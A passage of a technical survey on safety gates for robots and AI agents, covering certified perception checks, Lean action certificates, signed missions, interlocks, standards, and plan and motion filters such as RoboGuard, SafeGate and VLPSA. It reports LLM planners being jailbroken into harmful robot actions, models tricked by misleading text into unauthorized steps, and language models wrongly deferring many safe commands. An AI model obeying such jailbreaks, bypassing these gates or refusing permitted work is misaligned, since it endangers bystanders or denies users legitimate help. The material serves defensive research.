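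The researchers ran this checker on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several lane-detection errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. The check also failed when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded, and these false stops would be common in heavy traffic. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which Jackson and colleagues consider too slow for a production car. In tests with the model car, they put misleading strips of tape on the floor, and the checker rejected the wrong lane lines every time.

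A more dangerous error occurs when software mistakes a band of sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line, as a Tesla apparently did in a video the researchers examined. To imitate this, they put one of two tape lines on a raised platform so that the pair still looked right to the camera. They required the certificate to include LiDAR points from both lines, and the checker rejected it because one line wasn't on the ground.

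In that experiment, the checker had to rely on unverified software to locate the ground. Richmond designed an additional certificate for the ground's position, but the controller sometimes took more than 20 seconds to produce it.

A separate lane-following demonstration did include signatures. A simulated camera signed and timestamped each image, and the checker accepted an image only if it was less than 0.8 seconds old and newer than any it had received. If no certificate arrived for 0.8 seconds, the checker ordered a stop. It caught all four malicious controllers that the researchers wrote: one proposed false lines, one altered the image or timestamp, one sent old images, and one sent nothing.

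Timestamps are one way to tie a proof to the present moment. But a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m in 0.8 seconds, so a real gate would need a time limit shorter than that or a larger safety margin.

### Moving objects in simulation

The original LiDAR certificate takes no account of movement. It treats everything beyond the stopping distance as safe, including a lorry driving towards the car. Guajardo and colleagues designed a fuller certificate and tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller sorts the LiDAR points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The checker then makes five checks:

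- neighbouring points in an object are close together
- their velocities agree
- every part of the view ahead contains at least one point
- points labelled as ground are at ground level
- no object is within the stopping distance, allowing for its movement

The first two checks are meant to stop the controller from merging two objects into one, such as a pedestrian and a parked car. They can't detect when it splits one object in two.

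The researchers tried four scenarios. They based one, a bicycle crossing the road, on Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. In the frame they published, the controller had already separated the bicycle from its surroundings, and the checker found the bicycle too close for the car's speed. The example demonstrates the stopping rule but doesn't reproduce the perception failure that contributed to the real crash. The researchers give no error rates, and their checks don't allow for sensor noise.

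The certificate also represents sky and anything out of range as points at infinite distance. This weakens the physical argument, because a pulse that doesn't return may have hit a shiny or very dark obstacle rather than passed through empty air.

Two other master's theses from the project report similar demonstrations. Wang (2020), in *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing*, describes success in "simple scenarios". Chow (2021), in *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR*, gives examples of the monitors detecting unsafe situations in real driving data, on the model car and in simulation.

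### What the controller may be unable to show

A LiDAR certificate contains only shapes and distances. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same gap, so the checker stops the car for both. A controller that discards a shower of small stones as snow may get its certificate accepted.

The checker also judges each frame alone, so it misses evidence that appears only over several frames, such as a fluttering bag moving differently from a rock, or lane lines reappearing after a lorry has passed. Giving the checker a memory would make it more complicated. Richmond suggests making the controller submit evidence from several moments instead, which would keep most of the work outside the trusted base.

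The design also adds a cause of false stops. If a bug prevents the controller from producing a good certificate, the car stops even though the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think this is reasonable when the software has failed, but admit it is a problem where stopping is risky.

The most basic assumption behind these certificates is that the controller has a logical argument to submit. In end-to-end machine learning, a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, and it may produce no lane lines or list of objects along the way. This is a bigger problem for a claim such as "the other driver will give way", which depends on interpreting someone's behaviour, than for the LiDAR certificate. A separate program could select LiDAR points showing that the road is clear, however the network made its decision.

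### Action certificates in Lean

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes certificates for AI agents that use software tools. The certificates are written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs whose small core, the kernel, checks each proof. The proposal isn't aimed at robots, but its structure could apply to them.

Each certificate records an action and the state of the system before and after it, together with proofs of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition must hold in the state before the action. For example, an agent may delete a file only if it is in a permitted folder and more than 30 days old. The postcondition compares the two states, and might require that every other file is unchanged. A longer certificate links several actions by proving that each one starts in the state where the previous one ended.

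A gate can check the precondition before an action, but the postcondition only afterward. For a robot, this resembles ModelPlex's separate tests of the command and the movement.

The proof that every step in a chain meets its conditions uses no unproved assumptions, not even Lean's standard axioms. Koomullil warns that this doesn't show that the conditions people wrote are adequate. In the published outline, the conditions are also part of the certificate, so a dishonest proposer could supply conditions that are always true. The gate must check that the conditions are the owner's, as Necula required a proof to concern the consumer's own policy.

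Koomullil tested a gate of this kind on an agent that managed files. GPT-5, the model behind the agent, almost always refused malicious instructions, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The gate blocked 12, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The gate blocked none of six permitted actions that changed or deleted files.

The result fell well short of Koomullil's target of 95%. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions, which the rules allowed up to a limit of five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other action moved a recent file, and no rule covered the age of files being moved. The gate enforced its rules correctly, but the rules didn't cover everything Koomullil had classed as unsafe.

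Koomullil has implemented the certificates for actions that happen one after another. There are only specifications for simultaneous actions, rules about the order of actions, and agents that can't observe everything. A robot would most need the version for agents that can't observe everything, because a Lean proof about stopping distance, like the warehouse robot's checker, relies on the software's record of how much floor is clear. Certified control instead requires signed readings as evidence of the clear distance.

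## Signatures, secure hardware and interlocks

A digital signature is a short piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If somebody alters the signed message, the check fails. On a robot, a signature can show that a particular sensor produced a reading or that a particular person approved a job. It doesn't show that the reading is accurate or that the job is safe, so the robot also needs a proof gate. It needs hardware that can stop the motors if the signature check or the proof check fails.

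### From a signed mission to the motor

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that must carry a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. A language model plans the trip, and the design treats the model as an untrusted proposer.

Software first turns the operator's request into a structured mission. The mission names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and any limits on speed or force. It also contains conditions on the robot's state, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number used only once. The operator confirms the mission and signs it with a secret key. Each time the planner proposes an action, a program called the authorization gate works through these steps:

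1. It checks the operator's certificate and signature.
2. It rejects the mission if the expiry time has passed.
3. It looks up the mission and its nonce in a stored register, and rejects a mission that the robot has already completed or the operator has revoked.
4. It compares the robot named in the mission with the robot it is running on.
5. It compares the action with the mission's limits, including the conditions on the robot's current state.
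6. It asks for further approval if the action is risky, such as a supervisor's signature before the robot enters a restricted area.

A separate safety gate then checks the movement itself. The command goes on to the motor controller only if both gates accept it.

If someone records the signed mission and resends it the next day, the expiry check rejects it. If they resend it at 14:10 on the same day, just after the delivery, the register shows that the robot has already completed the mission. The register has to survive a power cut, because a used nonce looks new again if the robot restarts from an old backup. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore call for stable storage, a counter that can only go up, or a trusted remote copy. The expiry check also depends on a clock that nobody can turn back.

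Evidence about the robot's surroundings goes out of date much faster than an approval, so the safety gate needs a separate time limit for that evidence. For example, Richmond's lane-following checker allowed 0.8 seconds for a camera image.

To show why a robot needs both gates, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven actions that were physically safe but unauthorized, such as delivering to the wrong place. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, while the two gates together rejected them and accepted seven legitimate actions. In 240 further trials, the researchers gave two language models misleading text along with a signed mission. The models proposed unauthorized actions in 109 trials, and the authorization gate rejected all of those actions.

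These results are encouraging but preliminary. The tests provide little evidence about false stops, because a gate that wrongly refused a third of legitimate actions would still accept seven in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers haven't yet run the gate with a simulator or a robot. In an early trial, it approved a return to base with a charged battery because nobody had written into the mission that the battery had to be low.

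### A valid signature on a wrong reading

Suppose a fault in the warehouse robot's distance sensor adds 0.7 m to every reading. When a box is 0.6 m away, the sensor reports 1.3 m and signs the report. The signature is valid because the sensor produced that number and nobody changed it. The reported distance exceeds the 0.95 m the robot needs to stop from 1.2 m/s, so the gate lets it keep driving.

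The gate refuses only when the reported distance falls below 0.95 m, and by then the box is actually 0.25 m away. The robot travels 0.30 m before its brakes engage, so it hits the box at full speed even though every signature was genuine and the checker's arithmetic was right.

The same problem affects a mission's conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava note that if the robot's software places it in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, a correct check can approve an action in the wrong room. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors. A second sensor that reported 0.6 m would expose the fault here, but two sensors on the same bent bracket could both be wrong.

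### Checking a computation without repeating it

A robot may also need evidence that other software did a calculation correctly. Repeating the calculation to check it may take too long or require private data. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching to each action a short cryptographic proof that a checker can verify without repeating the calculation.

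The method turns a rule into a polynomial that equals zero when the action obeys the rule and is positive when it doesn't. Suppose the robot may deliver only to station 101, and only package 1 or package 2. With *d* for the station and *p* for the package, the polynomial is

(*d* − 101)² + (*p* − 1)²(*p* − 2)²

Each equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Delivering package 2 to station 101 gives 0, but delivering it to station 103 gives 4, so the second delivery breaks the rule.

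A real policy produces far larger polynomials. The proposer uses a cryptographic proof system to show that it knows values that make them zero, and can keep some of those values secret. Broadly, the checker tests the claim at random points, where a false claim would almost certainly fail. The guarantee is slightly weaker than that of an ordinary mathematical proof because there is still a small chance that a false claim passes, and because the method relies on cryptographic assumptions.

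Gabbay's certificate contains the proof and identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings for checking. He acknowledges that it doesn't show that the policy is good or that the software translating the policy is free of bugs. A robot's owner would have to include a time or nonce in the public data, because the certificate has no separate field for either. The proof also has to tie the secret values to signed sensor readings. Otherwise the proposer could invent readings that show a clear floor and correctly prove that driving across it would be safe.

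Gabbay leaves benchmarks to future work, but two other projects have measured similar methods. *Prezta* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs to show that a request complies with an access policy. Producing a proof takes about 14 or 28 seconds, depending on the policy, and checking it takes 14 to 15.5 milliseconds. Much of the proving time is spent verifying a signature inside the proof, the step that would link a robot's proof to its sensors.

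*Hermes Seal* (2026), which proves statements about the integrity of a vehicle's perception, reports much shorter times. On a graphics processor, checking a proof takes 1 millisecond, or 11.1% of the total, which implies that the whole process, including producing the proof, takes about 9 milliseconds. Its proofs are probably faster because each uses a purpose-built set of equations, whereas *Prezta* proves that a general program ran correctly.

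A robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels almost 17 m in 14 seconds, so a proof that takes that long could be used to check a mission before the robot sets off, but not each movement. A nine-millisecond proof would be fast enough for individual movements if a useful safety rule fitted into equations of that size, but *Hermes Seal* doesn't show that such a rule fits.

### Hardware that withholds motion

A refusal has no effect unless something stops the motor. An interlock physically prevents motion unless a condition holds. Safe torque off is a common interlock for electric motors. The motor's drive produces torque by switching transistors in a precise pattern. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, so the motor can't produce torque whatever the drive's software commands.

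Safe torque off doesn't brake the motor, so a wheeled robot may coast and a raised arm may fall. Designers can add brakes that close under spring pressure when the power fails. They can also use the safe stop 1 function, which slows the motor under control before removing the torque.

A safety controller, a small computer separate from the one that plans the robot's movements, often triggers these functions. It usually has two channels, each able to stop the robot on its own. The software also has to reset a watchdog timer at regular intervals, so if it crashes, the timer runs out and the robot stops.

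A proof gate could use the same hardware by sending a short-lived permission with each command it accepts. If the checker crashes, the permissions stop arriving and the hardware stops the robot. But the proof must account for how long the hardware waits before it acts. At 1.0 m/s, the warehouse robot needs 0.76 m to stop. A watchdog that waits 50 milliseconds adds 5 cm, which brings the total to 0.81 m, more than the robot's 0.8 m of clear floor.

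Two channels help most when they fail independently. Suppose each fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours on average, and the robot tests both before every eight-hour shift. The chance that both fail independently during a shift is (8 × 10⁻⁵)², or 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, which averages 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, perhaps through overheating, the chance of a shared failure is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 250 times as high. A bug in a program that both channels run can also make them fail together, and a third channel running the same program would have the same bug. Proving the program correct protects against this.

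### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Both limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849 grades them by performance level (PL). For functions in frequent or continuous use, the grades correspond roughly as follows.

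| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b or c | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e | 1,140 years |

To reach a grade under ISO 13849, a circuit must have a low enough failure rate and also meet requirements on its structure, how well it detects its own faults, and how likely one cause is to disable both channels. IEC 61508 has similar rules for hardware and also requires a disciplined development process with independent assessment.

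ISO 10218 applies this approach to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the finished installation around it. The 2011 edition generally required PL d with two channels for safety functions such as protective stops. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, lowers them for small, slow robots, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

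A failure-rate target allows some failures. If 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year and a safety function just meets the limit for PL d, the fleet can expect up to 20 dangerous failures of that function a year. Most may injure nobody, because the function may not be needed when it fails. A mathematical proof allows no exceptions within its model, but the stopping-distance theorem does not cover how often a transistor in the brake circuit will fail.

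A robot needs both failure-rate figures and a proof, because the figures cover random hardware faults, while a proof can rule out some design errors that the figures don't cover. IEC 61508 recommends formal proof as a software technique at the higher safety integrity levels, but a developer can usually choose other methods. Neither a proof nor a low failure rate corrects a wrong assumption, such as an outdated braking figure.

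### Nvidia's Halos and open command limiters

NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes a 2026 platform that combines an AI computer with safety hardware. The main processor includes a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", which means that a designer could use it in a SIL 3 system, but a robot containing it wouldn't necessarily meet SIL 3. The platform also includes watchdogs and authenticated links to sensors and actuators. NVIDIA says two certification companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, have assessed its safety work. The vendor's account gives no accident or false-stop rates for robots.

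One Halos design uses cameras around a workplace to help protect people from robots. Software discards camera events that arrive too late. The safety island can slow or stop a robot, or temporarily mute the robot's own safety system. In NVIDIA's example, a forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. If the cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the safety island mutes the forklift's sensors so it can work at full speed. The onboard system comes back on if a person enters the area or the camera images deteriorate.

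Muting could prevent many false stops, but it puts the cameras and their AI software in the trusted base. If the software misses a person, the safety island may mute the forklift's protection even though the island itself is working perfectly. The island's SIL rating doesn't cover how often a neural network misses people, and NVIDIA gives no figure for this. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer design as a safety concept, which is less than certifying a working installation.

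Small open projects put a simpler check next to the motor. Manifund's *Sentinel*, a funding appeal, describes a circuit board that sits between the robot's software and its actuators and enforces fixed limits on position, speed, acceleration and effort. In the demonstration, an actuator may turn only between 10° and 170°. If the software requests an angle outside that range, the board substitutes the nearest permitted angle and logs the change. The board's developer, Keith Gariepy, chose to modify commands rather than block them, partly because needless stops would tempt users to bypass the board.

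Sentinel is a bench prototype, described in the appeal as "not a safety-rated device". Gariepy has postponed the tamper and bypass tests to a later stage. The board applies fixed limits and doesn't measure clearance. But keeping the limits on a separate board is sensible, because a crash in the main computer doesn't disable them.

### Hardware that erases its keys

Signatures lose their value if an attacker can copy the secret key. Tegmark and Omohundro want dangerous machines to keep their keys in hardware that erases the keys when it detects tampering, a response called zeroisation. An attacker who broke into the control box would then find no keys to sign commands with. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts depend on such hardware, only some of which exists.

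| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Protected key storage inside a processor | In phones and computers |
| Sealed module that erases its keys when attacked | On sale for cryptographic equipment |
| Similar enclosure around an AI chip | Proposed designs |
| Proof that an enclosure detects every possible physical attack | Open research problem |
| Sensors with provably valid readings | Open research problem |

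*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that some commercial security modules already erase their keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) identifies four devices from IBM and Private Machines that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The makers publish little about the devices' defences, and it is unclear whether the devices would withstand an attack by a government.

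*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing an AI chip and a small supervising processor in a similar enclosure. Tampering would erase the keys and could blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. The tamper response would be separate from the supervising processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers enclosures whose electrical properties generate the key, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. Such enclosures need no battery, but deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

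These designs are for computers in data centres. An enclosure on a robot would also have to survive knocks and vibration without erasing its keys. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could trigger a destructive response to disable a machine. On a moving robot, losing the keys has the same effect as a refusal, so the robot needs a fallback that works without them.

### Other paths to the motor

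A gate protects people only if no other path reaches the motor, so erasing the keys is useless if the motor's drive also accepts unsigned commands. In *Proposal*, a discussion of Sentinel on the Open Robotics forum, one participant writes that most real failures come from a second path the designers forgot, rather than from a weak check on the main one. The participant recommends sending test commands through other paths, switching off the supervising program to see whether the robot stops, and repeating the tests under heavy load.

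Chepuri and Srivastava assume in their proofs that nobody can insert commands after the authorization gate. They warn that the controller must never fall back on the planner's raw command when the gate crashes. The most reliable arrangement is physical, with the drive's only command line coming from the gate and safe torque off staying active until the gate releases it. Any second controller that can move the motor, including one for remote operation, needs to go through the same gate or its own interlock.

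A technician doing maintenance may legitimately need to move a robot that the gate would keep still. ISO 10218 allows this in a manual mode that limits the robot to 0.25 m/s. The technician has to hold a three-position switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder in alarm. A physical key can prevent software from selecting this mode, and the gate can keep enforcing a simpler rule while the mode is active. Returning the robot to normal work should require a deliberate reset.

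An update to the firmware, the software built into a device, can replace the gate itself. A processor with secure boot runs only code that carries the manufacturer's signature, and a version counter can stop anyone from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that firmware updates for its chip enclosures should require authorization from every designated party. But a signature shows only who approved the new code. VeriPhy's guarantee, for example, covers one specific machine-code program, so the developer has to run the proof tools again after any change. The robot could also require a new proof with each update and check it while stationary, which would apply Necula's original scheme to the gate's code.

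The settings need the same protection as the code. If someone changes the warehouse robot's assumed deceleration from 1.6 to 3.2 m/s², the calculated stopping distance at 1.2 m/s falls from 0.95 m to about 0.73 m. With 0.8 m of clear floor, the gate then accepts the command it used to refuse, even though its code, its signature and the robot's brakes haven't changed. The manufacturer therefore has to sign the settings as well, and someone has to test the brakes before approving a new value.

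## Gates for robots run by language and vision models

The warehouse robot's gate compares two distances, so an engineer can prove its rule in a few lines. Many newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, and their owners want them to follow rules that a stopping-distance formula doesn't cover, such as "don't enter the ward" or "don't hurt anyone". Two kinds of learned model run such robots, and a gate can check different things with each.

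A language model used as a planner picks steps from a list of commands the designers wrote, such as going to a room or picking up an object. Other software turns each step into motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the arm's next movements, usually in short batches, without first writing a plan.

A plan gate checks symbolic steps. It would reject the plan "go to the pharmacy, pick up the box, go to the ward" if a rule forbids entering the ward, but it can't detect whether the robot will hit a trolley on the way. A motion gate checks numbers such as distance, speed and force, so it would stop the robot before it hit the trolley. It can't keep the robot out of the ward unless someone marks the ward on its map. As Or notes, a control barrier function doesn't determine whether an action's meaning is acceptable.

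### RoboGuard

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe a plan gate called RoboGuard. They tested it mainly against jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to bypass a language model's safety training.

Before the robot starts, a designer supplies general rules and a description of the robot's commands. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software keeps a graph of the regions it can reach and the objects in them. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, applies the rules to this graph. It writes specific restrictions in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. If region 2 is hazardous, the restriction might be

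G ¬goto(region 2)

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".

RoboGuard converts the restrictions into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. It then runs the plan through the machine one step at a time. If the machine ends in a safe state, the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the restrictions.

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the result always satisfies the restrictions, whatever the planner proposed. They add that this makes the robot safe only if the restrictions match what the designer meant. A language model writes the restrictions, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

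The simulated tests used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, in three kinds of environment. An automated jailbreaking method made the unprotected planner comply in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, though the rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard still let all ten kinds of harmless task go ahead.

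The remaining failures occurred because the second language model failed to write necessary restrictions. In some tests, it had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped this model from reasoning step by step, the attackers' success rate in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the theorem still held.

On a real wheeled robot, the same attack method succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. This is encouraging, but an attack that works 8% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 35 attempts. In one run, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because there was nobody on the robot's map. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a restriction that stopped it from driving at them. If the mapping software had missed the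 person, RoboGuard would not have added the restriction.

### SafeGate, from instruction to contract

RoboGuard checks a plan, whereas SafeGate examines the instruction before anyone makes a plan. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, published in April, give "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" as an example of a command. SafeGate would handle it roughly as follows:

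1. A language model looks for hazards. It considers the command alone, then adds the room, then adds what the system knows about the person. At each level it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangers that the completed task would leave behind. For the coffee, it should report a possible burn and note that the daughter's age is unknown.
2. Software matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote. A template for hot liquids would list conditions that prevent a burn. The software flags any hazard that has no template.
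3. A fixed set of rules makes the decision, without a language model. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers if critical information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise authorizes the command. Here it should ask how old the daughter is.
4. If she is an adult, software fills in the templates and combines them into a contract. An invariant must hold throughout, such as "the cup is upright". A guard must hold before a particular action, such as "she is seated before the robot offers the cup". An abort condition, such as "a child comes within reach", stops the robot.
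5. A planner proposes a series of steps. A verifier works through them with the help of Z3, the solver that Jackson and colleagues used, and keeps track of what the robot is holding and which objects are hot. If the plan still breaks the contract after a limited number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.
6. While the robot works, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action. After any violation, it halts the robot and refuses all further actions.

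The check in stage 5 can establish only that the plan keeps to the contract. Whether the contract covers every danger depends on the language model in stage 1 and the people who wrote the templates. If the model misses the risk of a burn, the contract contains no condition about heat, and the plan passes.

### SafeGate's false passes and false stops

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four other systems on a synthetic test set of 230 commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. Two were ordinary language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to authorize, defer or reject each command. The other two were RoboGuard and SELP, an earlier system that extracts constraints from the text of a command. In the table, deferring a safe command counts as a false stop.

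| System | False passes (of 100 unsafe commands) | False stops (of 83 safe commands) | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | Cannot defer |

GPT-4o also authorized none of the unsafe commands, but SafeGate stopped far fewer safe ones. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands. The right response to these was to ask for more information, which it did for little more than a quarter of them.

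These figures cover only the first three stages, from the hazard analysis to the decision. They don't measure how well the contract, the verifier or the monitor works.

RoboGuard's 39 false passes are consistent with its earlier results because the two tests used different kinds of commands. Ravichandran and colleagues used jailbreaks to request recognizably harmful actions. Obi and colleagues included commands that are dangerous because information is missing, and RoboGuard has no way to request that information.

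In another test, with 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard authorized 28. Because every scenario was hazardous, the test did not measure whether SafeGate allows safe ones. Obi and colleagues tried the later stages on a real robot and describe them as useful, but give no counts.

### A filter for a vision-language-action model

A VLA doesn't output a list of steps for a plan gate to check, so researchers filter its movements instead. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) filters the movements of a VLA called π0.5 without retraining it.

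Their filter needs a barrier function *h* for whatever is on the table. Nobody can write a formula for each cluttered table by hand, so the software builds a three-dimensional map from depth sensors and solves Poisson's equation

∂²*h*/∂*x*² + ∂²*h*/∂*y*² + ∂²*h*/∂*z*² = *f*

with *h* fixed at zero on the obstacles' surfaces and *f* negative everywhere between them. This forces *h* to be positive in the free space, as a barrier function must be. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 1 m and *f* = −2, the solution is *h* = *x*(1 − *x*). It is zero at both walls and reaches its highest value, 0.25, halfway between them.

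The whole arm has to stay clear of obstacles, but the software can check only a finite number of points. It spaces points over the arm's surface and enlarges every obstacle by the spacing distance. If all the points stay outside the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm stays outside the real ones. When the gripper picks up an object, the software adds points around that object.

A map with 1 cm cells over the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds to process. Wilkinson and colleagues reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds by using 3 cm cells for the workspace and 1 cm cells only near the task. On the real arm, the VLA produced a new batch of 16 actions ten times a second. The filter ran 150 times a second, so the arm could react to a hand that appeared partway through a batch.

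In 1,600 simulated trials with obstacles, π0.5 avoided collisions 23.1% of the time alone and 91.2% of the time with the filter. The share of trials that the arm completed without a collision rose from 18.3% to 52.1%. The filter also caused false stops. On the tasks that varied the target object, overall completion fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the filter kept the arm away from objects that the VLA was trying to pick up.

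In theory, a filter that protects the whole arm should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions that still occurred to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator.

They also ran the filter on a Franka FR3 arm, whose VLA they had trained on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered arm hit several objects and the filtered arm hit none. In another run, the filtered arm completed the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. These runs are demonstrations, and the researchers don't report how many trials they ran.

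The arm has to touch the banana and the bowl, so a learned detector finds them and the software removes them from the obstacle map. This puts the detector in the trusted base. If someone is holding the banana, the detector's box around it may include their fingers, and the filter would then no longer protect them from the arm.

### A cup of scalding water

Suppose a robot hands someone a cup of water, 250 ml at 90 °C, moving its arm at 5 cm/s and touching nothing on the way. If the arm's effective mass is 4.3 kg, as in one of Thumm and colleagues' tests, its kinetic energy is about 0.005 joules, roughly a quarter of the strictest limit they used. The water would release about 58,000 joules in cooling to skin temperature, around ten million times the arm's kinetic energy. If the person finds the cup too hot and drops it, the water scalds them, even though the robot stayed within every limit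 on distance, speed and force. A signed mission wouldn't prevent the injury either, since the person may have asked for the water.

A plan gate could enforce the rule

G ((hot ∧ person) ⇒ ¬handover)

which means that the robot must never hand over a cup that is hot to a recipient who is a person. If a detector wrongly reports that the cup isn't hot, the rule permits the handover, and the proof that the plan obeys the rule is still correct.

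Suppose the detector misses the heat of 5% of hot cups and, independently, fails to recognize 2% of recipients as people. The gate then allows 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%, of the handovers it should refuse, and each of these has a valid proof.

An ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature, so a detector that uses one has to infer heat from clues such as steam. An infrared thermometer would provide better evidence. The gate could also treat every cup as hot until a reading shows otherwise, but this would cause false stops with cold drinks whenever the thermometer failed. Someone would still have to decide which temperature counts as hot. Water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, and children burn faster than adults.

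The rule may also be too narrow. A robot could obey it and still leave the cup on a low table beside a toddler. SafeGate's category for dangers that remain after a task is meant to cover this case, but it works only if the language model identifies the danger.

A motion filter can also enforce semantic constraints, which are rules that depend on what an object is or what state it is in. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions one such filter, by Brunke and colleagues, which uses barrier functions. A constraint of this kind could make a spill less likely by keeping a full cup upright, but it would apply only if the software recognized that the cup was full.

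### One rule, several translations

Translating a rule into logic can also change its meaning. The instruction "don't enter the ward while patients are asleep" could become either

G (asleep ⇒ ¬enter) or G (asleep ⇒ ¬in ward)

If the robot enters at 9:55 p.m. and is still there when the patients fall asleep at 10, it obeys the first version but breaks the second. A checker can prove compliance with either version, but not which one the hospital wanted.

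*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Cognizant AI Lab, measured this problem in simulation. A robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide. The centre cell is forbidden unless the arm first takes the cube to a checkpoint without breaking the rules, which turns a sign green. If the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

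The researchers wrote these rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic for legal reasoning in which one rule can override another and a violation can create a duty to put things right. For each possible push, a learned model predicts the result, and other trained software reads the cube's position from the prediction. The logic then determines whether the result would be legal, and the planner discards illegal pushes.

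Over 400 runs, the arm obeyed the law 64.7% of the time, compared with about 11% for a planner that ignored it. The arm also responded to changes in the law, moving the cube into the centre 7.4% of the time when this was possible but illegal and 53.5% of the time when the sign permitted it. Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) explains that the push was the same in both cases and only its legal status had changed.

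Waldner and colleagues report two difficulties. The first, which they call the grounding isomorphism gap, is that errors in perception and prediction give the logic false facts. When the planner used the simulator's true positions, the arm obeyed the law 93% of the time. The learned software's average error was 3.1 cm, but 1% of errors were 19 cm or more, which is wider than a cell. These errors also triggered needless repairs. In 68 of the 129 cases where the law required the arm to move the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there. Treating the cube as 4 cm larger raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%, though that margin can't cover the largest errors.

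The second difficulty, the ontological isomorphism gap, is that one legal conclusion can become several physical limits. "Not in the centre cell" might apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube. If the midpoint is 1 cm outside the cell, 3.5 cm of the cube may still be inside. The rule might also apply along the cube's entire path or only where it comes to rest. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading, compliance with the centre-cell rule ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. They propose publishing each rule with the physical definition its drafters intended.

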